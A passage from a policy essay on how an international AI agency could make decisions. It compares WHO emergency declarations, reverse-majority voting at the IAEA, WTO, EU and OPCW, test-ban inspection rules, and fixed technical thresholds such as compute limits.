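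The director-general has to consider the affected government's information, a standard checklist for assessing outbreaks, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international travel. The director-general picks the committee from a roster of experts and should include at least one nominated by the affected country. That country may put its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement. Member states don't vote at any stage, and the Regulations give them no procedure for overturning a declaration. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) sets out the latest amendments to these rules.

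A declaration is closer to a technical finding than to a compliance determination, because it does not accuse a government of breaking its obligations. But it goes beyond a finding, because a director-general who declares an emergency must also issue temporary recommendations. The same official therefore decides whether there is an emergency and proposes what to do about it.

### Five declarations

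The table compares four well-known decisions with the one in 2026. Times for the 2014 and 2026 Ebola outbreaks run from laboratory confirmation, and times for the other outbreaks run from the first reports.

| Emergency | Evidence at declaration | Committee's advice | Time taken | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa, 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths | In favour, at its first meeting | About 4½ months | An independent panel found the delay unjustifiable |
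| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 17 July 2019 | More than 2,500 cases and almost 1,700 deaths | Against three times, then in favour | About 11½ months | Critics said the committee had added a test of its own |
| COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | More than 7,700 cases in China, and others in 18 countries | Divided, then in favour a week later | About 1 month | An independent panel thought the criteria were probably met by 22 January |
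| Mpox, 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and five deaths | Nine against, six in favour | About 10 weeks | Disputed; cases began to fall in August |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases | In favour, two days after the declaration | 2 days | The US secretary of state called the WHO "a little late" |

Margaret Chan, the director-general in 2014, did not convene a committee until August, although Médecins Sans Frontières had warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents in which staff discussed an emergency declaration in June. They warned that the affected countries might see it as a "hostile act", and worried that it could damage those countries' economies. These documents are the best evidence that staff anticipated political reactions,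 because they were written at the time. The WHO had also been accused of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic, which may have made it more cautious.

In 2018 and 2019 the delay came from the committee. In June 2019, after the virus had reached Uganda, the committee's acting chair said a declaration would bring no clear benefit. Both countries were already sharing information, and members feared that other governments would respond by closing borders. Critics objected that the test under the Regulations is whether an outbreak endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response, not whether declaring an emergency would help. The critics had the better reading of the text, but it would be strange to expect experts to ignore the consequences of their answer. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice each time. The committee changed its view in July,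 days after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

An AI agency could run into the same problem if finding a model dangerous automatically triggered a public alarm. Staff who thought the alarm would do more harm than good would have a reason to find the model safe. If the decision to raise the alarm were separate, they could report the danger without exaggerating or concealing it.

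The COVID-19 committee split at its first meeting, on 22 and 23 January 2020, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January and declared one two days later, after the committee had come to support it. Critics accused him of deferring to China. The timing is consistent with that, but also with reluctance to overrule a divided committee before the case count rose more than tenfold in a week. Many governments did little in February despite the declaration, so it is hard to say how much an earlier one would have achieved.

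In July 2022 Tedros declared mpox an emergency against his committee's advice, which no director-general had done before. The committee's sceptics had pointed out that mpox was causing few deaths, and that a declaration might stigmatise men who have sex with men, who made up most of the cases. Until his decision, committees had in practice held a veto that the Regulations do not give them.

### Did sole authority make decisions faster?

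Even the slowest of these declarations came in less than half the 27 months that the IAEA's board took to find Iran in non-compliance in 2005. The comparison favors the WHO, though, because an outbreak is easier to acknowledge than a violation. The rule also cannot explain why the five cases differed so much in speed. A director-general had to be willing to use the power, and until 2022 they were willing only when a committee agreed.

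Tedros may have changed his approach because he no longer needed governments' votes. A WHO director-general may serve two terms. He was still in his first when he waited in 2019 and 2020, and had already won his second by the time he overruled the committee. But Chan delayed in 2014 even though she was in her second term, and Tedros may instead have learned from the criticism over COVID-19. Mpox was also spreading in dozens of countries, so he was not singling out one powerful government.

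### The 2026 declaration

On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Four health workers had died within four days. According to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), a laboratory in Kinshasa identified the Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, on 15 May. Tedros consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and declared an emergency on 17 May.

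The director-general made his decision before convening a committee. He told reporters, in a briefing that WHO (2026) published, that no director-general had done this before. Article 12 seems to allow it when the affected governments agree, though a critic could reply that the article also lists the committee's advice among the things a director-general must consider. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, so there was little reason to pursue the argument.

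Tedros acted on thin evidence. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports "significant uncertainties" about how many people were infected and how far the disease had spread. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two people who had travelled from the DRC were ill in Uganda's capital with no apparent link to each other. Staff inferred from this that the outbreak was probably much larger than the confirmed cases suggested.

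One piece of that evidence was wrong. The WHO announced a confirmed case in Kinshasa, and the Los Angeles Times' *WHO declares global health emergency over Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda* (2026) reported it as a sign of wider spread. A second test was negative, and the WHO corrected its statement the same day. The mistake mattered little because the declaration did not depend on that case, but a similar mistake about the chips in the undeclared data centre could determine the outcome.

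Member states could have voted quickly this time because their annual assembly opened in Geneva the next day, but in most months they would have had to call a special meeting. In UNOG Newsroom's *WHO Director General update on Ebola in DRC and Uganda* (2026), Tedros tells the assembly's delegates, "I did not do this lightly." Both affected governments had agreed to the declaration, so this case does not show whether he would have acted as fast against their wishes.

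Most of the delay came before the director-general had anything to decide. Anderson (2026) reports in *WHO* that officials thought the outbreak had started a couple of months earlier. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to the only laboratory in the country that could test for the virus, and the usual Ebola tests were designed for a different strain. When Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, complained that the WHO had been late, Tedros answered that it supports countries' work rather than replacing it. He had a point, since the WHO cannot declare an emergency over an outbreak that nobody has detected.

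The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counts 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, and by 17 November WHO (2026) had reports of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Uganda did much better. In WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee praised it for having no new cases since 16 July. Uganda had started with two imported cases, while Ituri was in the middle of a war, so local conditions explain the contrast better than the declaration does.

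### Why do states accept this power?

The obvious explanation is that a declaration requires very little of governments. The temporary recommendations that come with it are advice, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them. The Ebola recommendations, published in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), advise other countries not to suspend flights or turn away travellers from the affected ones. WHO had given similar advice when it declared the emergency, but Anderson reports that the United States barred citizens of the DRC and Uganda from entering.

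A declaration can still affect governments. The Regulations generally stop WHO staff from passing a country's confidential outbreak reports to other members, and an emergency declaration lifts that restriction. Travel bans can also do serious economic damage, and the affected government may get little in return. According to the Los Angeles Times, experts said a second mpox declaration, in 2024, did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to affected countries quickly.

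When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, after COVID-19, they left this power with the director-general and added the power to declare a higher level of alert, a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, a communicable disease must need a rapid international response and must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or be at high risk of doing so. The director-general must now also send governments the evidence behind the recommendations and tell them who sat on the committee. A new committee of member states will oversee how countries carry out the Regulations, but it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and cannot review declarations.

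India proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of the recommendations, but other governments did not accept this. They were willing to let the director-general make a more alarming finding, but not impose the response. That supports the view that states tolerate his power because they can ignore his advice.

But reports by OPCW staff on who used chemical weapons do not bind governments either, and two dozen states still voted against letting staff produce them. The WHO's power probably also survives because a declaration blames nobody for the outbreak. An AI agency's director-general could have a similar power to warn the world about a dangerous model, but the warning would nearly always point to a particular company and its government. The power to order a developer to pause a training run would go much further, since the developer could not simply ignore the order.

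Even non-binding powers can provoke a backlash. Under the Regulations, an amendment applies to every member that does not reject it in time, and WHO (2024) set 19 July 2025 as the deadline for most countries. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments the day before, citing its sovereignty. It had already given notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. President Donald Trump's order blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19 and for failing to show that it was independent of other member states' political influence. Part of his stated complaint was therefore that the staff were not independent enough, at least from China.

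The United States' notice period for leaving the WHO has run out, but the WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal by May 2026, according to CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid what it owed for that year, and it still owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025. Argentina has also announced its withdrawal. The WHO has cut its budget by about 21%, or nearly $1 billion, and eliminated hundreds of jobs. Tedros could still declare the Ebola emergency without anyone's permission, but by 20 May he had released only $3.9 million from the WHO's emergency fund to fight it.

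## Can staff decisions stand unless states vote to overturn them?

Several treaties let a decision by officials or independent experts take effect unless governments gather enough votes to stop it. Under such a rule, an accused state can't escape a decision just because its allies withhold their support. But governments that lose under these rules have found other ways to resist. One of the boldest of these rules, which covers chemical-weapons inspections, has never been used.

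Under an ordinary voting rule, there is no finding against a state unless enough members vote for one. If the threshold counts all members, a government that abstains helps the accused state as much as one that votes no. Under a reverse rule, the finding stands unless its opponents collect enough votes to overturn it, so every abstention helps keep it in place.

### The 2025 vote on Iran under five rules

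On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The other two of the board's 35 members, Paraguay and Venezuela, could not take part, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The board counts only votes for and against, and under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* a tie defeats the proposal.

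The table applies four other rules to the same votes. The two-thirds and reverse-majority thresholds count all 35 members.

| Rule | What decides the result | Votes in June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the actual rule) | 12 of 22 in favour | 19 in favour | Finding adopted |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 in favour | 19 in favour | Finding fails |
| Reverse simple majority | 18 of 35 against | 3 against | Finding stands |
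| Reverse three-quarters | 27 of 35 against | 3 against | Finding stands |
| Negative consensus | Nobody objects to rejecting it | 19 in favour | Finding stands |

Only the two-thirds rule changes the outcome. Under it, Iran would have escaped a finding with only three governments on its side, because 11 others took no position. The 2005 finding against Iran would also have failed, with 22 votes in the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). Two later resolutions would have failed too. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that the June 2024 censure passed by 20 to 2 with 12 abstentions, and Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* records a vote of 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions in November 2025. Even the September 2026 decision to report Iran to the Security Council would have fallen short, with 23 votes. The 2006 decision to report Iran would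 still have passed, with 27 votes, but a two-thirds rule would have given members that took no position far more power than Iran's supporters.

The June vote was too one-sided to show a drawback of reverse rules, which is that a finding can stand even when more members oppose it than support it. Suppose 12 of the board's 35 members had supported the finding, 14 had opposed it and 9 had abstained. The finding would fail under the board's actual rule. Under a reverse simple majority it would stand, because overturning it would take 18 votes. It could survive 26 votes against it under a three-quarters threshold, and 34 under negative consensus.

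Governments would also vote differently if the rule changed. A small state that buys its weapons from Russia might not dare to vote against Iran, but under a reverse rule it could let the finding stand by abstaining. This is probably the best practical argument for the reverse rule. The drawback is that a finding may carry less weight later if no government had to support it. The 19 governments that voted for the finding in June 2025 would find it harder to disown than if they had stayed silent.

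### How trade rulings became almost automatic

The World Trade Organization has the most extreme reverse rule and has used one the longest. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel of experts heard each dispute, but its report took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block the ruling. Since 1995, members have had to adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it, as *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* (2012) explains.

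The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any member at the meeting. Rejecting a report requires consensus, so the government that won the case would have to go along with it, which it has no reason to do. The same rule applies when a government asks for a panel, so the accused government can't prevent the hearing either. WITA's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026) counts 490 meetings of the members' Dispute Settlement Body between 1995 and 2024. The members have never rejected a report by consensus.

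WTO panellists serve in a personal capacity, not as staff. The secretariat proposes them, usually three for each case, and they cannot come from a country involved in the dispute unless the parties agree. Governments gave control of the result to people who resemble arbitrators more than inspectors, so the WTO is a better precedent for an independent compliance panel than for a powerful secretariat.

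*Adoption and Implementation of Reports* credits negative consensus with making this probably the most effective system of its kind. That was a reasonable judgment in 2012, but the rule left governments with no practical way to correct a bad report. World Economic Forum (2015) uses a model of jury voting to explain a related weakness of unanimity, that members cannot use their votes to signal doubts about a proposal without blocking it. Under negative consensus, by contrast, members cannot block a finding unless all of them vote to reject it. Thirty governments could have evidence that inspectors had miscounted the chips in a data centre and vote to reject the finding, but it would still stand if a single rival of the host country supported it.

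### Who can stop an inspection?

Negotiators of the chemical-weapons and nuclear-test treaties settled this question differently, a few years apart. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The accuser and the accused may not take part in that decision. The council can keep discussing the case afterwards, but this must not delay the inspectors.

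Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to object. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, only 39 members can vote but blocking still takes 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if nine decline.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. Member states must vote to start an inspection, but once inspectors have arrived, it continues unless states vote to stop it. The table compares the two treaties, using the treaty text published by the test-ban organisation, CTBTO (2023).

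| Decision | If the council does nothing | Votes needed to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Start a chemical-weapons challenge inspection | It goes ahead | 31 of 41 against, within 12 hours |
| Start a nuclear-test inspection | It does not happen | 30 of 51 in favour, within 96 hours |
| Continue after the inspectors' progress report | It continues | 26 of 51 against, within 72 hours |
| Drill for evidence underground | No drilling | 26 of 51 in favour |
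| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | It ends | 26 of 51 in favour |
| End early, as the inspectors recommend | It ends | 34 of 51 against |

The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes the negotiation that produced this mixture. The United States wanted a "red light" system, in which inspections would go ahead unless a majority of the council voted to stop them, because radioactive traces fade and a guilty state could destroy evidence during a long debate. China wanted a "green light" system, in which two-thirds or three-quarters of the council would have to approve an inspection. It feared that other governments would use inspections to harass it or spy on its military sites, and India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel had similar worries. The chairman proposed requiring a simple majority in favour. China refused to sign on those terms, and in August 1996 the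 United States accepted a requirement of 30 votes in favour.

Australia had suggested a cleverer compromise. If the agency's own monitoring stations had detected the event, an inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected. If the evidence came only from a government's intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve. This addressed China's complaint, because a rival's spy agency could not start an inspection by itself. But data that every member could examine would still lead to a quick inspection. Negotiators did not adopt the idea, but it would suit an AI agency well, since its evidence might come both from its own satellite analysis and from rival governments.

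Neither inspection rule has a record that could show which is better. The test-ban treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its inspectors have only practised. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that they had held exercises and planned another for 2025.

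No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can show that it did.

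The most likely reason is that the treaty makes inspections hard to stop but lets only governments request them. A government that requests one must publicly accuse another, may have to reveal what its spies know, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused could retaliate with a request of its own. Staff would face fewer of these problems, but FDD (2021), a Washington research institute, points out that the OPCW's director-general cannot ask to investigate suspicious sites on his own authority. That is why the mission to Syria in 2014 needed Syria's consent. An AI treaty that copied the three-quarters rule but let only states make requests might never lead to an inspection either.

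### Defaults that favour mining

The International Seabed Authority decides who may mine the ocean floor outside national waters. Each applicant's plan is examined by a commission of experts, who are nominated by governments and elected by the Authority's council. Under a 1994 agreement, if the commission recommends approval, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the council members who vote reject it, including a majority in each of the council's four groups of members. If the council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the recommended plan is approved automatically.

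The chambers make rejection much harder than a two-thirds requirement alone would. The council has 36 members, but three of the chambers contain only four states each: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters of those metals from mines on land. Two states can deny a plan's opponents a majority in any of these chambers, so two investor states could save a plan that the other 34 members wanted to reject.

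This reverse rule applies only when the commission recommends approving a plan. If the commission recommends against a plan, or makes no recommendation, the council can still approve it under its ordinary procedure. The authority has approved around thirty exploration contracts, but it had not approved any commercial mining by the end of 2025. Critics of deep-sea mining object that the rule gives mining companies the benefit of the doubt.

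They have a point, and it applies beyond mining. A reverse rule protects the experts' approvals as well as their warnings. People who propose such rules for dangerous technologies usually imagine officials raising an alarm that politicians would like to ignore. But if an AI agency licensed large training runs this way, a council with serious doubts about a developer's safety plan might be unable to stop the run.

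### Fines that nobody had to pay

In the European Union, some penalties for breaking budget rules take effect on the recommendation of the European Commission, the EU's executive, unless governments vote to reject them. The EU adopted this default after governments had shown that they would not punish one another. Its rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP. In November 2003 the Commission recommended stronger measures against France and Germany, but too few finance ministers voted for them, and the ministers suspended the procedure instead.

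After the debt crisis, EU legislators introduced reverse majority voting in the Six-Pack, a set of laws passed in 2011 that tightened supervision of national budgets. When the Commission recommended fining a euro country that had failed to reduce its deficit, the fine took effect unless ministers rejected it within ten days by a qualified majority. That meant at least 55% of the euro countries entitled to vote, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The country facing the fine could not vote. *The Reverse Majority Voting under the ‘Six Pack’* examines whether this method is compatible with the EU treaties.

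The legal doubt arises because the EU treaties already set out how ministers vote on deficits, and an ordinary law can't override a treaty. An AI agency could avoid that doubt by putting any reverse voting rule in its founding treaty.

The main test of the rule came in July 2016. Ministers had found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to cut their deficits. Spain's deficit was 5.1% of GDP in 2015, against a target of 4.2%. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, roughly €2 billion for Spain, but the law let the Commission propose less if a country asked for leniency and gave reasons. Both asked, and on 27 July the Commission proposed fines of zero. The ministers accepted this in August.

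Under the reverse rule, the recommended fine of zero would stand unless a qualified majority of ministers voted to change it. The rule was meant to stop governments from blocking punishment, but in this case it also made it harder for them to insist on a real fine.

### Do officials soften their proposals in advance?

Critics of reverse rules can cite the 2016 case as evidence that even officials who are hard to outvote will give way to pressure before a vote. Press reports at the time said that Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually a defender of strict budgets, had telephoned commissioners to argue for leniency towards Spain. If so, the lobbying moved from a vote that journalists could report to private calls before the proposal existed. But the commissioners may simply have thought a fine was a bad idea, because Portugal had only recently left an international bailout,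 Spain had very high unemployment, and a large fine would have made both deficits worse.

The result was no worse than under the old rule, since ministers had also spared France and Germany in 2003. Staff also adjust their language where there is no reverse rule, as the IAEA did when choosing between "breaches" and "failures". Reversing the default removes the fear of losing a vote as a reason for staff to be timid, but they may still worry about their budget, their next appointment, or whether governments will cooperate on the next case.

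In 2016 the EU waived Spain's fine for missing its deficit target, although nobody disputed the figures and ministers had already found that Spain missed the target. The EU had fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its deficit. Officials seem to find it easier to hold firm on whether somebody submitted false figures than on how much a struggling country should suffer. A smaller penalty may also be easier to impose, and in 2024 the EU cut the opening fine to no more than 0.05% of GDP.

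Making officials publish their measurements before they recommend a response can limit softening. If AI inspectors had already reported that a run used 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, they would have to explain a later proposal to do nothing. They could still skew the estimate, but other experts could then check whether 40% was a reasonable figure for the chips' average speed.

### What happens when a state attacks another part of the system?

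A government that can't block a decision may be able to disable the body that makes it. WTO members could not easily reject the rulings of the organization's standing court of appeal, the Appellate Body, but they appointed its judges by consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. In 2016 the United States refused to reappoint a South Korean judge, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. The court had seven seats and needed three judges for each case. By December 2019 only one judge was left, so it could hear no new appeals.

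This also undermined the reverse rule for panel reports. Under WTO rules, members can't adopt a report while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore in effect veto a report, as it could before 1995, by appealing to a court that has no judges, which leaves the case unresolved indefinitely. Indonesia and the United States have both done so.

US officials complained that the judges had missed deadlines and invented obligations that governments never accepted. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, accuses the United States of using the dispute as a "crowbar" to remodel the WTO in its own interest, but agrees that the dispute rules badly need a review. Members promised to carry out that review within five years of founding the organisation but never did.

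The reverse rule may have contributed to the conflict. Governments had made the adoption of rulings nearly automatic but still required consensus to change the rules that judges applied. They can adopt a binding interpretation of those rules by a three-quarters majority, but never have. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) warned more than a decade before the blockade that deadlock among governments was overloading the judges and could damage their legitimacy. A lower threshold for overturning rulings would have given the United States a legitimate way to pursue its complaints, but it probably wouldn't have satisfied the United States, because most members supported the Appellate Body. By 2025, 130 of them had backed a proposal to start filling the vacant seats.

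Better drafting could have prevented the blockade, at least in the form it took. When the parties to a dispute can't agree on panellists within 20 days, either may ask the WTO's director-general to appoint them, so governments kept getting panels while the Appellate Body emptied. If the treaty had included a similar fallback for appeal judges, or let them stay in office until members chose successors, one government could not have shut down the Appellate Body by blocking appointments.

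Appointing the judges by vote would also have worked. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* notes that the WTO's founding agreement allows a vote where consensus fails, and that governments expected one another to block consensus only over a vital national interest. But the dispute rules require consensus in the Dispute Settlement Body, and other members have not tried to outvote the United States. The EU, China, Canada and others instead set up an arbitration scheme to hear appeals among themselves. The scheme preserves binding rulings only between the governments that join it.

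An AI agency would need the same kind of protection for every decision its inspectors depend on. Last year's budget could continue until members agreed on a new one, and a deputy could take over if they failed to choose a director-general. A determined great power could still resist, because no voting rule can make a government pay its dues, admit inspectors or remain a member. But it would have to openly break its obligations or leave, which is harder than withholding consent at a meeting.

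### Which AI decisions would suit a reverse rule?

Inspections are probably the staff decisions best suited to standing unless states vote to overturn them. A host could easily delete machine logs during a delay, while a mistaken inspection does limited harm if the inspectors protect the host's secrets. If overturning a decision took three-quarters of a 30-member council, the host's allies would need 23 votes to stop a visit to an undeclared data centre, so they would fail if eight members did not vote.

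The treaty should let staff start the process, because no state has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. It could then borrow Australia's distinction and send inspectors by default if the agency's own analysis of satellite images and electricity records pointed to an undeclared run. If the only evidence was a rival's intelligence, states would have to vote to approve the inspection. This would answer part of the objection that China made in 1996 and might well make again.

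A temporary order to pause a training run is a harder case, because it could cost the developer a great deal and staff might have miscalculated. An order from the director-general might take effect at once and lapse after ten days unless the council voted to extend it, and a simple majority could cancel it sooner. The staff's decision would stand by default while speed mattered most, and governments would have to take responsibility for any longer pause.

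Changes to technical methods, such as how to count operations when training stops and restarts, could take effect unless a member objects. The test-ban treaty has such a procedure for administrative and technical matters. If the council recommends a change, it takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case it goes to an ordinary decision. The EU also lets some AI rules take effect unless its legislators object. But when one objection is enough, the United States or China might object to every change that affected its companies. A reverse majority, under which a change stands unless a majority votes against it, would be less vulnerable to this. The treaty would still have to prevent staff from lowering the 10²⁶ limit itself by calling that a technical change.

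Letting staff decisions stand by default is less suited to compliance findings if the same staff gather the evidence and propose the verdict. Under negative consensus, a finding stands unless every government agrees to reject it, so one hostile government could uphold any accusation. States have accepted nearly automatic verdicts at the WTO, but the WTO gives them independent panellists and, until 2019, also gave them an appeal. For an AI agency without such panels, the IAEA's rule is a reasonable middle course. Governments must vote for a finding, but abstentions don't count as votes against it.

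Letting staff decisions stand unless states vote to overturn them would help least with penalties that every member has to carry out. If the council didn't overturn a decision to stop chip sales to a state, members might be legally bound to comply, but an unwilling exporter could still refuse. The WTO avoids this problem by authorising the injured government to retaliate with its own trade measures unless all members object. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to let chip-exporting states suspend sales without breaking their trade commitments. That would work only if those states wanted to suspend sales.

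## Should fixed technical triggers replace staff judgment?

Governments that distrust an agency's staff, and one another, could try to settle decisions in advance by writing bright-line triggers into the treaty. A bright-line trigger is a measurable threshold with a fixed consequence for crossing it, such as a ban on any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Such triggers prevent some arguments, but somebody still has to choose how to measure, and the best-known arms-control limits have still required judgment in other ways. For AI, numerical thresholds look more useful for deciding when staff must investigate than for deciding what happens next.

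### What a rule costs

Lawyers call a precise command, such as a speed limit, a rule, and a general one, such as a duty to drive safely, a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply.

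A rule is therefore worth writing if enough cases will come up. Suppose that negotiating a compute limit takes 30 staff-years more than agreeing to ban "dangerous" training runs, but that checking each run takes 0.2 staff-years under the limit and 2 under the ban. The limit saves 1.8 staff-years per run, so it makes up for the extra negotiating time after 30 ÷ 1.8, or about 17 runs. If the limit goes out of date in two years, it saves time overall only if the agency checks at least 17 runs before then.

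Kaplow also argues that people follow a rule more closely when they can easily work out in advance what it requires of them. Compute limits meet this condition, because a developer has to budget for chips and electricity before a run starts and so knows roughly how many operations it will use. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so a developer often learns which side of a capability threshold the model falls on only after paying for the training. Such a threshold therefore often lacks this advantage of a rule, even though it contains a number.

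Kaplow also separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. Negotiators could avoid some of the mistakes that a single limit causes by writing a more detailed rule, with one limit for general models and a lower one for models trained on biological data. But more detail doesn't help when the technology changes after they write the rule.

### How arms-control agreements use numbers

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The agency also estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, and plutonium still inside used reactor fuel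 in one to three months. Under the traditional criteria, these estimates help determine how often inspectors visit.

An advisory group of safeguards experts proposed values for these goals in 1977 and called them provisional guidelines, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Nearly fifty years later, the agency still uses 8 and 25 kilograms. Cochran's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had proposed cutting both by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to 1 kilogram. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. The choice between 4 and 8 kilograms is partly about the IAEA's budget because, Moore adds, the lower value would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and member states already give it too little money.

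Cochran also found that the agency's goals were inconsistent. The agency aimed to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although it estimated that a state could shape the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. He thought even a month was too short for diplomats to do anything useful.

Nuclear inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy in a plant's plutonium accounts looks innocent, because a fixed threshold can be smaller than the measurement error. Cochran describes a plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and the accounts at such plants typically fail to balance by 0.5 to 1%, which is 4 to 8 kilograms. At a plant ten times larger, the gap could be 40 to 80 kilograms. If a gap of 8 kilograms automatically put a state in violation, an honest operator of the larger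 plant might exceed the threshold every month or two.

Staff also judge how much inspection each country needs. Under the traditional inspection criteria, they assumed that any state might have a secret workshop for making bomb parts. Under the state-level concept, which Russia and others resisted, they consider six factors, including a state's technical abilities and its record of cooperation. If they find nothing that "in [their] judgement" gives cause for concern, they can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and may then inspect some facilities less. Two countries with the same 8 kilograms can therefore have different inspection schedules.

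Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the limits depend on how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. A member may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, and only for purposes such as medical research or testing gas masks. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics. A plant site must declare phosgene production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. Thousands of industrial sites are open to inspection, but the OPCW carries out at most a few hundred inspections a year, so its staff choose which sites to visit, partly by a weighted lottery.

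The negotiators added a general standard to the tonnage thresholds. Any toxic chemical, in any amount, counts as a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it. Without that standard, the convention would barely have covered the chlorine attacks in Syria, because chlorine is on none of its lists. The lists can also become outdated. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents only in 2019, after somebody used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020.

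The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 looks like the purest case of a numerical limit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons of TNT. Each government estimated the other's yields from earthquake sensors. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looked bigger there, by roughly 0.4 units of magnitude. Since a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.8 units, an analyst who used a Nevada formula without correction would overestimate a Soviet test by a factor of

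10^(0.4 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 3.2

A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 470. American experts knew that they had to correct for the rock but disagreed about how much. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so they had to judge whether a breach was slight and unintended.

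They narrowed the dispute by measuring together. In 1988 each side took instruments to the other's test site and recorded an explosion, and a 1990 protocol gave them the right to measure larger tests on site. An AI agency could do the same cheaply. Before any dispute arose, inspectors could run a known workload in data centres in several countries and check how accurately their methods estimated the number of operations. That might settle whether chips in a typical run average 30% or 40% of their peak speed, the question that determined the outcome of the invented data-centre case.

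None of these three limits carries an automatic penalty. A likely reason, which the IAEA gave in a booklet from the early 1980s, is that states are very reluctant to specify in advance how they would punish a breach. The IAEA expected their reactions to depend on the offender's geopolitical situation. A treaty that stopped every training run above a fixed limit, whoever was running it, would require governments to make a commitment they have avoided elsewhere.

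### How fast does a compute limit go out of date?

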